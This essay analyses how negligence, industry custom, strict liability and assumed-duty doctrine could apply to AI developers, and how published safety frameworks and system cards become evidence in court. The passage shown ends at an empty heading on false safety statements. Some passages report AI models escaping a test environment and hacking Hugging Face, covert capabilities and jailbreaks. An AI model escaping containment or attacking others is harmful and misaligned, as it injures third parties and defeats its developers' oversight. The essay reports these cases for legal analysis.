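# Legal standards of care for AI developers and the effect of liability on safety research

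## Negligence law and the safety documents AI developers publish

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Negligence, its most general branch, makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and it applies to AI developers as it does to everyone else. These developers also publish a good deal about the safety of their systems, including test results, accounts of incidents and policies on dangerous capabilities, partly by choice and partly because recent laws require it.

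Can a court use a safety practice that companies adopted voluntarily as the standard for deciding whether they were negligent? And does the threat of lawsuits lead companies to do more safety research, less, or the same amount with more of the effort spent on documents?

Courts treat the ordinary practice of an industry as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a company that publishes a new testing procedure may help create a legal obligation for itself if its competitors adopt it. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on how to trace blame for harm done by AI systems, products liability law has long allowed plaintiffs to use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A company that expects this may hesitate to publish a finding, or to run the study that would produce it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan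 and Anderljung raised this concern in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

The same records can help a defendant, though. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged the suicide. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the company's answer, in which OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and that its public safety scorecard showed this.

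### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. Details therefore differ from state to state, but the outline of negligence is much the same everywhere. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007) sets it out clearly. A restaurant worker named Kasey took his prescription painkillers to a staff party and gave eight of them to a co-worker's girlfriend. The co-worker took the pills from her, had been drinking, and died in his sleep. His mother sued. To win, she had to prove four things:

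- a duty, meaning a legal obligation on Kasey to conform to some standard of care;
- a breach of that standard;
- a causal connection between his conduct and the death;
- actual damage.

The court held that people with a prescription owe a duty of care when they give their drugs to others. It did not decide whether Kasey had been careless, because the only question before it was duty.

Duty is a yes-or-no question about a whole category of cases, and a defendant who owes no duty is not liable for negligence, however unreasonable the conduct was. The standard of care is what a person who owes a duty must do to satisfy it. For an AI developer, duty concerns whether it owes anything to a stranger whose computer a criminal attacks using its model, while the standard of care concerns whether two weeks of testing before release was enough. Published safety practices matter mostly to the standard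 of care.

A court can still reject a negligence claim for lack of a duty before it considers those practices. The law imposes a broad duty to avoid causing physical injury, but a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer has no claim because the developer owed no duty to prevent that kind of loss. A developer could therefore ignore its entire published safety policy and still face no negligence liability for such a fraud, unless courts extend the duty, as he thinks they should.

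To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to think it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The first part can be hard to prove in AI cases. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous advice and the plaintiff proves that the developer did not test it adequately. She must also show that more testing would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have found the fault and delayed the release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability for AI, considers this a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the usual rule would bar a whole class of plausible claims.

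### How a court decides what reasonable care was

Under California's standard jury instruction on negligence, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, lists the usual considerations as how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. For example, driving at night carries some risk but is not negligent in itself, while driving at night well over the speed limit on a winding residential road probably is.

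Negligence law expects more care from people with expert knowledge. Doctors must meet the standard that prevails in their profession, and *Operational Agency* argues that AI developers should similarly owe care in proportion to their skill and knowledge. The more a company's research department learns about how its models fail, the more a jury can expect the company to have done about those failures. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose son died by suicide after prolonged use of a role-playing chatbot, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks and released the product anyway.

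The judge rules on duty, which is a matter of law, and the jury usually decides breach and causation, which are matters of fact. Neither is likely to know much about machine learning, so both depend on expert witnesses. In federal courts, the judge must examine an expert's qualifications and methods before the jury hears the testimony. Ramakrishnan expects injured people to have trouble finding such experts. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and the outside organisations that test models depend on the companies' goodwill for access. If Ramakrishnan is right, a company's own published documents will probably carry more weight than such documents would in, for example, a medical case, where a plaintiff can call on thousands of practising doctors.

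Courts have decided few relevant cases, and most tort claims settle before judgment. The makers of the chatbot in *Garcia*, for example, agreed to settle that suit and four related ones in January 2026. Fathom also objects that a jury may have to decide, years later, which tests a company should have run, when the field has since changed greatly.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. One form covers activities that the law regards as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil illustrates it with rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger, and proposes treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Courts have been reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

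Plaintiffs already sue AI companies under products liability, a form of strict liability. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to show that the seller was careless. In principle, then, a products case over a chatbot is about the chatbot rather than what the developer tested, what it knew, and who overruled whom, as it would be in a negligence case. In practice the two overlap. Several tests for defective design weigh risks against benefits much as a negligence jury would, and evidence that a company knew of a danger can bring punitive damages under either theory. So strict liability would not remove developers' incentive to avoid creating awkward records.

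Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled in American law. The federal trial court in *Garcia* held in 2025 that a chatbot is a product, while a California state court had held in 2023 that social media platforms are not. In the European Union, the 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. Even where AI is a product, product liability applies only to sale or distribution, so it does not cover a model stolen from the developer's servers or one that causes damage while the company is using it internally. Negligence law covers both cases, and Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports three suits filed in San Francisco that plead both product liability and negligence.

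### What developers publish

The documents fall into four kinds, and all of them began as voluntary practice.

A safety framework states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and a revised version remains in force. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, most of them after governments and developers met at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. The commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept them. This vagueness also limits their use in court, because a jury cannot easily find that a company broke them.

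A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests. OpenAI published one for GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

A risk report assesses how dangerous a company's models are, given the safeguards around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, on eight numbered claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists its own limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Such disclosures are useful to other researchers, but they would also be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

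Some safety documents disclose incidents. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a developer asks its model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI publicly called this a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. In the same month four organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,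 Meta and SpaceX, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of reported incidents at the companies.

Both suits rest on California's law against unfair business practices, not on negligence, and no court has ruled on the allegations. They show how quickly plaintiffs can use an account of an incident to argue about what a company should have foreseen. They do not show that disclosure led to the lawsuits, since the victim of a break-in may well notice it without being told.

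Some of this publishing is now mandatory. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state government summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. The European Union and New York have comparable rules.

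### Safety research and compliance reporting

Spending on "safety" can mean two different activities. Safety research is work to find out something not yet known about how AI systems fail or how to prevent those failures. Compliance reporting is work to produce the documents that a law, a regulator or a litigation defence calls for.

One project at Anthropic is a clear case of research, because nobody could have known its result beforehand. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method was to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) described this as "a research problem" on which progress would be hard to predict. In October the company announced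 that it had succeeded, after comparing an automated system with the results of bug bounties run between April and September.

The summaries that SB 53 requires, by default every three months, are a clear case of compliance reporting. They give the state of California useful information, but the company learns nothing new from writing them because it has already assessed the risks.

Many activities are both legal compliance and research. SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice each require developers to assess whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. A company that runs such a test for a mandatory report is complying with the law, and it is also doing research if the test is hard enough that the staff do not know how the model will perform. But a team could rerun last year's test on a model that will obviously get the same score, and the paragraph in its report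 might look identical. To prevent this, the European code calls for properly equipped evaluators and recommends giving them at least twenty business days with a model before release.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much research a company does by counting its safety staff or published pages. Companies sometimes separate the two kinds of work in their documents. Anthropic keeps a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance document is the weaker of the two and places no binding limits on the company's internal use of its models.

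## When industry practice becomes evidence of reasonable care

The leading American case on industry practice concerned two tugboats without working radios. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. A radio forecast the previous evening had predicted stronger winds, but the only radios aboard belonged to the crews and did not work. The trial judge held the tugs unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, because they had no proper receivers. Their owner appealed.

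In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court for New York upheld a ruling against the owner of tugs without working radios, even though only one towing company on the Atlantic coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the final say on what care is required. The case arose under maritime law, but lawyers treat it as a general statement about negligence.

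Hand also gave a narrower reason, which was enough to decide the case. He found no real custom about radios, because some tugs had them and others did not. Where practice is divided, a court can conclude that the more careful firms were right. A receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. An AI developer could lose on the same reasoning. The plaintiff would need to show only that some competitors took an inexpensive precaution that the defendant left out, not that the whole industry was careless.

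Causation was easy to establish in *Hooper* because the tugs would have received the evening forecast if their radios had worked. Another master had already taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, after a milder forecast and a falling barometer, and three more tows followed him.

*Operational Agency* extends the case to AI by arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them, as tug owners had a duty to listen for weather warnings. The comparison works best for a specific warning with an obvious response. A tug master who heard that a gale was coming knew to seek shelter, but engineers who read a log entry about odd model behaviour may not know whether anything is wrong, let alone how to fix it.

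### Custom is evidence, not proof

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often adopt but do not have to follow. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, following a custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence that the defendant was negligent, but neither settles the question. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is likewise evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive".

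Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that skips a test most of its competitors run can therefore expect to have to explain why.

Under the Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), both sides may use evidence of industry practice in the same trial. A foul ball fractured the skull of Spencer Ludman, a high school baseball player, while he stood in a gap in the fence of the visitors' dugout. His expert witness told the jury that ASTM, which publishes technical standards, recommended fencing across the whole opening of a sunken dugout. A national federation of high schools recommended sixty feet between a dugout and the foul line, and this dugout was thirty feet away. No statute required the school to follow either recommendation.

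The court held that Ludman had enough evidence for a jury to decide the case. But it also ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had not let the school show the jury the dugouts of nine other schools in its conference, most of which had similar gaps. The voluntary standards had helped Ludman, and evidence that ordinary practice fell short of one of them might have helped the school. An AI case could easily look like this, with a government body recommending a precaution that most developers do not take.

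The Iowa opinion also addresses what counts as a custom. It quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham, who observed that courts seldom count how many firms follow a practice but seem to assume that at least a majority of the relevant firms must. A custom must also concern the same type of conduct as the case at hand. In an earlier case, the court rejected an attempt to judge a bridge on a private road by the design criteria for public highways, because the traffic was so different. A defendant also cannot rely on a custom that is plainly careless. The court once refused to admit evidence that people commonly dumped spoiled molasses wherever it was convenient.

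The requirement of similar conduct could matter a great deal for AI. The criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score safety frameworks come partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. A plaintiff's expert might use such criteria to argue that the whole AI industry has lagged. The defendant would reply that training a language model has little in common with running a nuclear plant, and a court would have to decide whether the risks are similar enough for the comparison to help a jury.

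### Weighing a precaution without a custom

Fifteen years after *Hooper*, Hand gave a more general account of reasonable care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The employee who looked after it had been away for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs, which had pumps and could have saved it. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended.

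Hand wrote that whether the owner was careless depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B < P × L, that is, if the burden is less than the loss multiplied by its probability. The court held that the company should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the company had to bear part of the loss.

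Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a precaution's cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an AI developer could improve the isolation of its test environment for $2 million, and a model's escape would cause $500 million of damage. If the upgrade cuts the probability of an escape from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of 1% × $500 million, or $5 million. That exceeds its cost, so leaving it out is careless. If the upgrade cuts the probability only to 1.9%, it prevents an expected loss of $0.5 million, and leaving it out is not careless. The break-even point is a cut of 0.4 percentage points.

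Multiplying the original 2% by $500 million and comparing the upgrade's cost with that $10 million would be a mistake. The upgrade would look worthwhile in both cases, even though it leaves nearly all of the danger in place in the second.

A developer that reasonably leaves out the weaker upgrade is not liable to its victims in negligence, even if a model escapes the next day and does the full $500 million of damage. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. For people who think it is not, the natural alternative is strict liability.

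For a new kind of AI risk, nobody knows whether the upgrade would be effective or weak. A jury that thought the two equally likely would expect it to cut the risk by an average of 0.55 percentage points, worth $2.75 million, and would find the developer careless, but a jury that thought the weak version more than twice as likely would not. Data cannot settle those odds when the accident has happened once or never. Developers' own safety frameworks are little help because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

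A court in this position has good reason to look at what other developers do. If most of them bought the upgrade, that suggests well-informed people with their own money at stake thought it was worth the price. Hand himself suggested in *Carroll Towing* that if barges in the harbour customarily went unattended at night, the custom might control, though he did not have to decide the point.

Industry practice is weaker evidence of reasonable care when the likely victims are strangers to the firms. A firm pays the full cost of a precaution, but if it expects to escape some lawsuits, it will count only part of the harm that the precaution prevents. The barge owner in *Hooper* had a contract with the tug company and could at least have asked for radios. Someone whose computer is damaged by an escaped model has no such contract, so nobody bargains on her behalf as industry practices develop. Van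 der Merwe and colleagues add that competition can weaken firms' incentives to be careful when a rival is careless. Courts should therefore give more weight to a precaution that firms commonly take, which they have evidently found affordable, than to a common omission, which may only mean that none of them expected to pay for the damage.

### Should AI engineers be judged like doctors?

Ordinary businesses cannot set their own standard of care, but courts have traditionally allowed the professions to do so. A plaintiff suing a doctor had to show that the doctor departed from the profession's accepted practice, and a jury could not decide that the practice itself was careless. Older cases asked whether the doctor had used methods that the relevant branch of medicine recognised as "customary and proper", a phrase quoted in the Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *a new standard of care for medical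 liability* (2025).

Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that competent doctors and lawyers often disagree strongly about the best approach, so a single test of reasonableness would force juries to choose between schools of thought. The professional rule, which Choi calls "customary care", avoids this because a practitioner who follows a recognised minority approach meets the standard even if most colleagues think it is wrong.

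The rule is already weakening in medicine. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a new Restatement on medical malpractice, which defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge regarded as competent among similar clinicians in similar circumstances. According to a *JAMA* summary reproduced in the Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries can now sometimes override customary practice, but many courts will continue to rely heavily on it for the time being because each state decides whether to adopt the change.

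In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, law professor Choi calls the professional rule "arguably" a better fit for AI engineers, because practices are changing quickly and AI companies and their products vary so much that one standard of reasonableness would be hard to define. He argues that the rule would still have some force, because experts would have to testify in court about industry custom, which would make it public, and obviously unacceptable conduct would still count as negligence without expert testimony.

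He also sees reasons why ordinary reasonableness might work. Commercial AI systems use fairly similar methods, the most capable ones use a narrow range of designs, and the developer community is small, so its members may come to agree on good practice.

Choi's longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), is less favourable to the professional rule than the word "arguably" suggests. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the professional rule could give statements of AI ethics legal weight as part of the community's custom, while ordinary reasonable care might expose AI engineers to a far greater risk of liability. According to Private Law Theory's *AI Misfeasance or AI Malpractice?*, Choi concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term. Sharma (2025) also reads him as sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers. She wants AI engineering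 to become a full profession with its own governing institutions, and doubts that changing the standard of care would reform the industry without them.

The professional rule seems poorly suited to the companies that build the most advanced models. Only about a dozen have published safety frameworks, and they compete for the same customers. If they could define due care, they would decide how much they owe to strangers, with no licensing body to discipline a firm that does too little. It would also bring into AI law a rule that the leading restatement of medical law has just moved away from.

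Whichever rule applies, a new safety technique does not become compulsory as soon as someone publishes it. Choi writes that the law would not expect a reasonable AI engineer to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. *Hooper* qualifies this for precautions that are cheap and known to work. Evidence of custom will matter most for the many techniques in between, which some developers use but whose benefits are uncertain, such as new methods for monitoring a model's behaviour.

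### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further than most writers on this subject. They say they have established that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government agency that develops technical standards. NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on how organisations should identify and manage the risks of AI. The argument runs as follows:

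1. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where an industry commonly does less.
2. NIST's framework describes reasonable practice, because the agency has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely.
3. A 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends a plan to halt the development or deployment of any system that poses an unacceptable risk.
4. Many leading developers do not appear to have such a plan.
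5. These developers are therefore already in breach of their duty of care, and would be liable for any damage that follows.

*Hooper* supports the first step of the argument, but it does not require a court to adopt a standard because a respected body wrote it. Hand relied on evidence that radio receivers were cheap, reliable and highly protective, rather than deferring to an authority. A plaintiff relying on NIST would still need evidence that a halt plan is worth its cost.

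The plaintiff's argument also depends on whether Kierans and colleagues are describing a custom or criticising one. They call documentation with a halt plan "the accepted standard of practice" for developing advanced models, but then acknowledge that many developers appear to have no such plan. If most firms do not follow a practice, it is not their custom in Abraham's sense, and the plaintiff must argue instead, as in *Hooper*, that the industry has lagged. That argument is available but harder, because the defendant can tell the jury that its competitors behaved in the same way.

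The NIST framework is also rather loose for this purpose. NIST invites organisations to apply it to suit their needs and resources, and Kierans and colleagues admit that neither the framework nor its supplement provides a clear template for the developers of the most advanced models. Choi's stronger criticism is that the framework lists broad values such as safety, fairness and accountability but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", and that NIST concedes experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks. A jury could use the framework to find that a company should have had some plan for halting a dangerous system. But the jury could not use it to determine what level of danger is unacceptable, and a company with a one-page plan could claim to have complied.

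Kierans and colleagues add that the companies committed to the White House in 2023 to follow NIST's standards. The wording they quote is weaker. The companies promise to work towards sharing information about risks, and the NIST framework is given as an example of a "forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared standards. This promise does not commit them to writing a halt plan, though what a company's own promises can be used to prove against it is a separate question.

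The claim that companies lack these plans relies on a 2024 source and needs to be checked for each company. Some published safety frameworks may contain what NIST recommends, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that companies might have unpublished plans.

### A custom of twelve companies

A plaintiff could cite the frameworks that developers have published instead of relying on NIST. This may be more promising because the documents come from the industry, but it also has difficulties.

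Whether a practice is customary depends on which companies the court compares the defendant with. Among the twelve companies that have frameworks, seven must follow a practice to make a majority. Among the five largest developers, three are enough. If the group includes every business that adapts an existing model for its own use, hardly any of the published practices are customary. In a group of five or twelve, one company's decision to adopt or abandon a test can create or destroy a majority, which is unlikely in an industry of several thousand.

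The frameworks also agree more in outline than in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". A plaintiff could probably show that leading developers commonly test for some dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, but it would be much harder to show a custom about how long the tests should take or what result should stop a release. Most lawsuits will be about such details, because a large developer that ran no tests would be an unusual defendant.

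A practice must also have been customary when the defendant acted. Developers often rewrite their frameworks, and a lawsuit may reach trial years after the model's release. Evidence that everyone now uses a safeguard does not prove that anyone used it then. Frequent rewriting might also end a practice before it spreads enough to become customary. Some developers may see an advantage in this, because a practice that spreads creates an expectation that they must then meet. Some genomic researchers came to expect the same of disclosing findings to participants.

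A developer's published framework states what it intends to do, while a custom is what firms actually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits, and cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The Iowa Supreme Court requires a witness who knows the custom as a matter of fact. For AI developers, that witness will often be a current or former employee, and the plaintiff may need a court order to obtain the records, though the published framework gives her a starting point.

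### Showing that the missing precaution mattered

Kierans and colleagues say that a company without a halt plan would be liable for the damage that follows from not having one. That liability would depend on proving causation. If a criminal used a model to write malicious software, and the developer had no plan for halting a dangerous release, the plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable plan would have classed the model as too dangerous and that the company would then have held it back. She might also have to show that the criminal could not have done the same damage with a competitor's model. In *Hooper*, by comparison, the court had to decide only whether a radio would have picked up the forecast and what a prudent master would then have done.

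Some victims will never be able to raise these questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never discover that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was.

Developers have weaker defenses on other points of causation. Choi thinks a developer would have little success arguing that its model acted unpredictably and so broke the causal chain, since the developer was responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. Courts have also sometimes held that malicious users are foreseeable. These doctrines help a plaintiff who can connect the developer's conduct to her injury, but they do not prove that a particular missing document would have prevented the injury. The NIST framework will therefore help plaintiffs more when it recommends a specific technical step whose effect an expert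 can test than when it recommends a process.

### What courts have done with the NIST framework

In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc writes that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, but names no ruling in which a court applied the NIST framework. If courts are doing so, much of the argument over *Catastrophic Liability* is out of date. The post's two citations on the standard of care in negligence are to a 2000 South Carolina case about a school district and a 2012 federal case about a cruise line, both more than a decade older than the framework. Later, Fryc says more cautiously that courts "can" use industry standards in this way.

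The older cases support that weaker claim. The court in the South Carolina case described evidence of industry standards as often highly probative, and the court in the cruise-line case said that advisory guidelines are admissible but not conclusive. *Ludman* also supports it. A judge would therefore probably let a jury hear about the NIST framework, at least through an expert who could explain its relevance. Some states give companies that follow the framework a statutory defence, but those statutes do not show what courts would do on their own.

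Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors have had written guidelines for decades. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, say that no case has ever held that medical practice guidelines constitute the standard of care. Both were involved in the new malpractice Restatement and wrote to oppose a provision that lets doctors use compliance with an authoritative guideline as a defence but gives patients no equivalent right to use a breach as proof. They are therefore advocates, but a single contrary case would refute their claim. They also cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations and say many of the guidelines conflict. If courts have been this slow to treat detailed clinical guidelines as the legal standard, they are unlikely to do so soon with a general framework for managing AI risks.

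Following a standard does not guarantee protection either. Fryc lists cases in which manufacturers had met industry standards but could not rely on them as a defense against punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. One manufacturer had resisted a safer design for economic reasons, and another knew of a remaining danger but neither warned customers nor fixed it. What an AI developer's staff knew could matter more than whether the developer had matched its competitors.

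## When a company's own published commitments are used against it

A plaintiff who cannot prove that a precaution is customary in the industry may still be able to point to the defendant's written promise to take it. Suppose an AI developer says in its safety framework that it will test every new model for four weeks, then releases one after two. Breaking the promise might be evidence that the company was careless. The promise itself might have created a duty of care towards people who would otherwise have no claim. If the company told the public that it was keeping the promise, it might also have broken consumer law, even if two weeks of testing was reasonable.

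### Breaking an internal rule

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Ruth Ann Wright sued after slipping on water in a store's garden area. Wal-Mart's employee manual was in evidence, and the trial judge told jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. Wright won, but the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it considered that instruction wrong.

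Negligence law measures a defendant against a reasonable person, not against the defendant's own opinion of what is reasonable. Wal-Mart's rules might also have demanded more than ordinary care, or served purposes unrelated to safety, such as making the store look tidy. As a matter of policy, the court also wanted companies to be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal obligations.

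If each company's own promises set its standard of care, a company that promised four weeks of model testing and did two would be negligent, while a rival that promised nothing and tested for one week might not be. Lawyers would then advise the first company to delete its promise.

The decision protects ambitious companies less than it may appear to. The court objected to what the judge had said about the manual, not to the jury seeing it, so a developer's rule can still help a plaintiff. The rule suggests that the precaution was possible and that the company knew of the danger, since people seldom write rules against dangers they have never thought of. It is also some evidence that the precaution was worth its cost, because the company presumably weighed the costs and benefits before committing itself. A competitor's practice is weaker evidence on this point, since the competitor has different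 models and costs.

How much the rule proves depends on why the company made it. Wal-Mart could say that it mops floors partly for appearance, but a developer can hardly say that about a rule that keeps dangerous models in an isolated test environment. It would have to tell the jury either that the rule was extra caution against a poorly understood risk, which is the kind of ambition *Wright* protects, or that it wrote the rule to reassure governments, a motive jurors may not like.

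*Wright* binds only Indiana's courts, though courts in many other states take much the same view. *SB 53 might actually pass*, a Transformer newsletter article written while California was still debating its safety framework law, predicted that published policies would help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. That prediction is consistent with *Wright* if jurors treat the policy as one piece of evidence among others.

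A plaintiff may also have trouble showing that the company broke its rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, without doing what its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that the model was the first to reach that category, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes the Midas Project's claim. In a negligence case, a jury would have to interpret the framework before it could consider whether a breach was careless, and the company that wrote it would argue for the narrower reading.

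Employees' recommendations can be as useful to a plaintiff as the commitments a company formally adopted. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Under the reasoning in *Wright*, the researchers' opinion does not define reasonable care either, since they may have wanted more monitoring than a reasonable company would pay for. But jurors would probably expect OpenAI to explain why it had not taken their advice.

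### Promises that other people rely on

A person who has no legal duty to protect someone can take on that duty by starting to protect them. *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) concerned a lighthouse whose lamp had gone out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but the US Supreme Court held that once it did, and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the lamp working or to warn that it was out.

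Sections 42 and 43 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts state the modern rule. Under section 42, a duty of reasonable care can arise when someone undertakes a service for another person and knows or should know that it will reduce that person's risk of physical harm. The duty applies if carelessness would leave the person in more danger than if nobody had offered the service, or if that person or somebody else relies on the service being done carefully. Section 43 extends the duty to third parties whom the service protects, and also applies it when the defendant has taken over a duty that someone else owed them.

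An AI developer's published commitment could, in principle, create a legal duty, which custom and internal rules do not. An injured stranger could then have a claim that she would not otherwise have, but only if somebody relied on the commitment or it made things worse.

Few of the people whom a safety framework is meant to protect have read it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack the electricity grid and a patient is injured when her hospital loses power. The developer's promise to test for hacking ability did not change her behaviour, and a careless test left her in no more danger than if the developer had promised nothing. Business customers are more likely to read the document, but their losses will usually be financial, which these sections do not cover, and they can negotiate a contract. Governments may rely on frameworks most. A legislature might put off regulating an industry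 that appears to be regulating itself, and section 43 counts reliance by people other than the victim. But the plaintiff would have to prove that the legislature would otherwise have passed a law and that the law would have prevented her injury, which few plaintiffs could do.

The rule fits chatbots better. If a company tells users that its chatbot recognises a person in crisis and directs them to help, a user or a parent might well rely on that and not look for help elsewhere, and the harm is physical. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), published by the Tech Justice Law Project, a man who survived a suicide attempt alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, and pleads "negligent undertaking" as a separate claim.

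Lawyers who defend such cases doubt that the theory will have much success. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, describes the plaintiffs' argument that AI companies assumed a duty to users when they set up safety teams and publicly emphasised users' well-being. As of early 2026, courts had not accepted a broad duty based on such general commitments. According to the article, these claims will probably depend on how specific the company's statements were and whether the plaintiff reasonably relied on them. The article takes the defence's side, but the Restatement supports its point about reliance, and a statement as general as "We care about your safety" gives a user very little to rely on.

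A developer that reviews conversations for threats of violence might have made a more definite undertaking. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A company that reads such conversations and decides whether to call the police is more like the lighthouse keeper than one that only publishes a policy. Even so, the victims would need to show that somebody relied on the reviews, or that the reviews left them in greater danger.

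A company can reduce its exposure to claims based on its own commitments by promising less or by promising in vaguer terms. The twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are already vague enough to make most such claims difficult.

### False statements about safety

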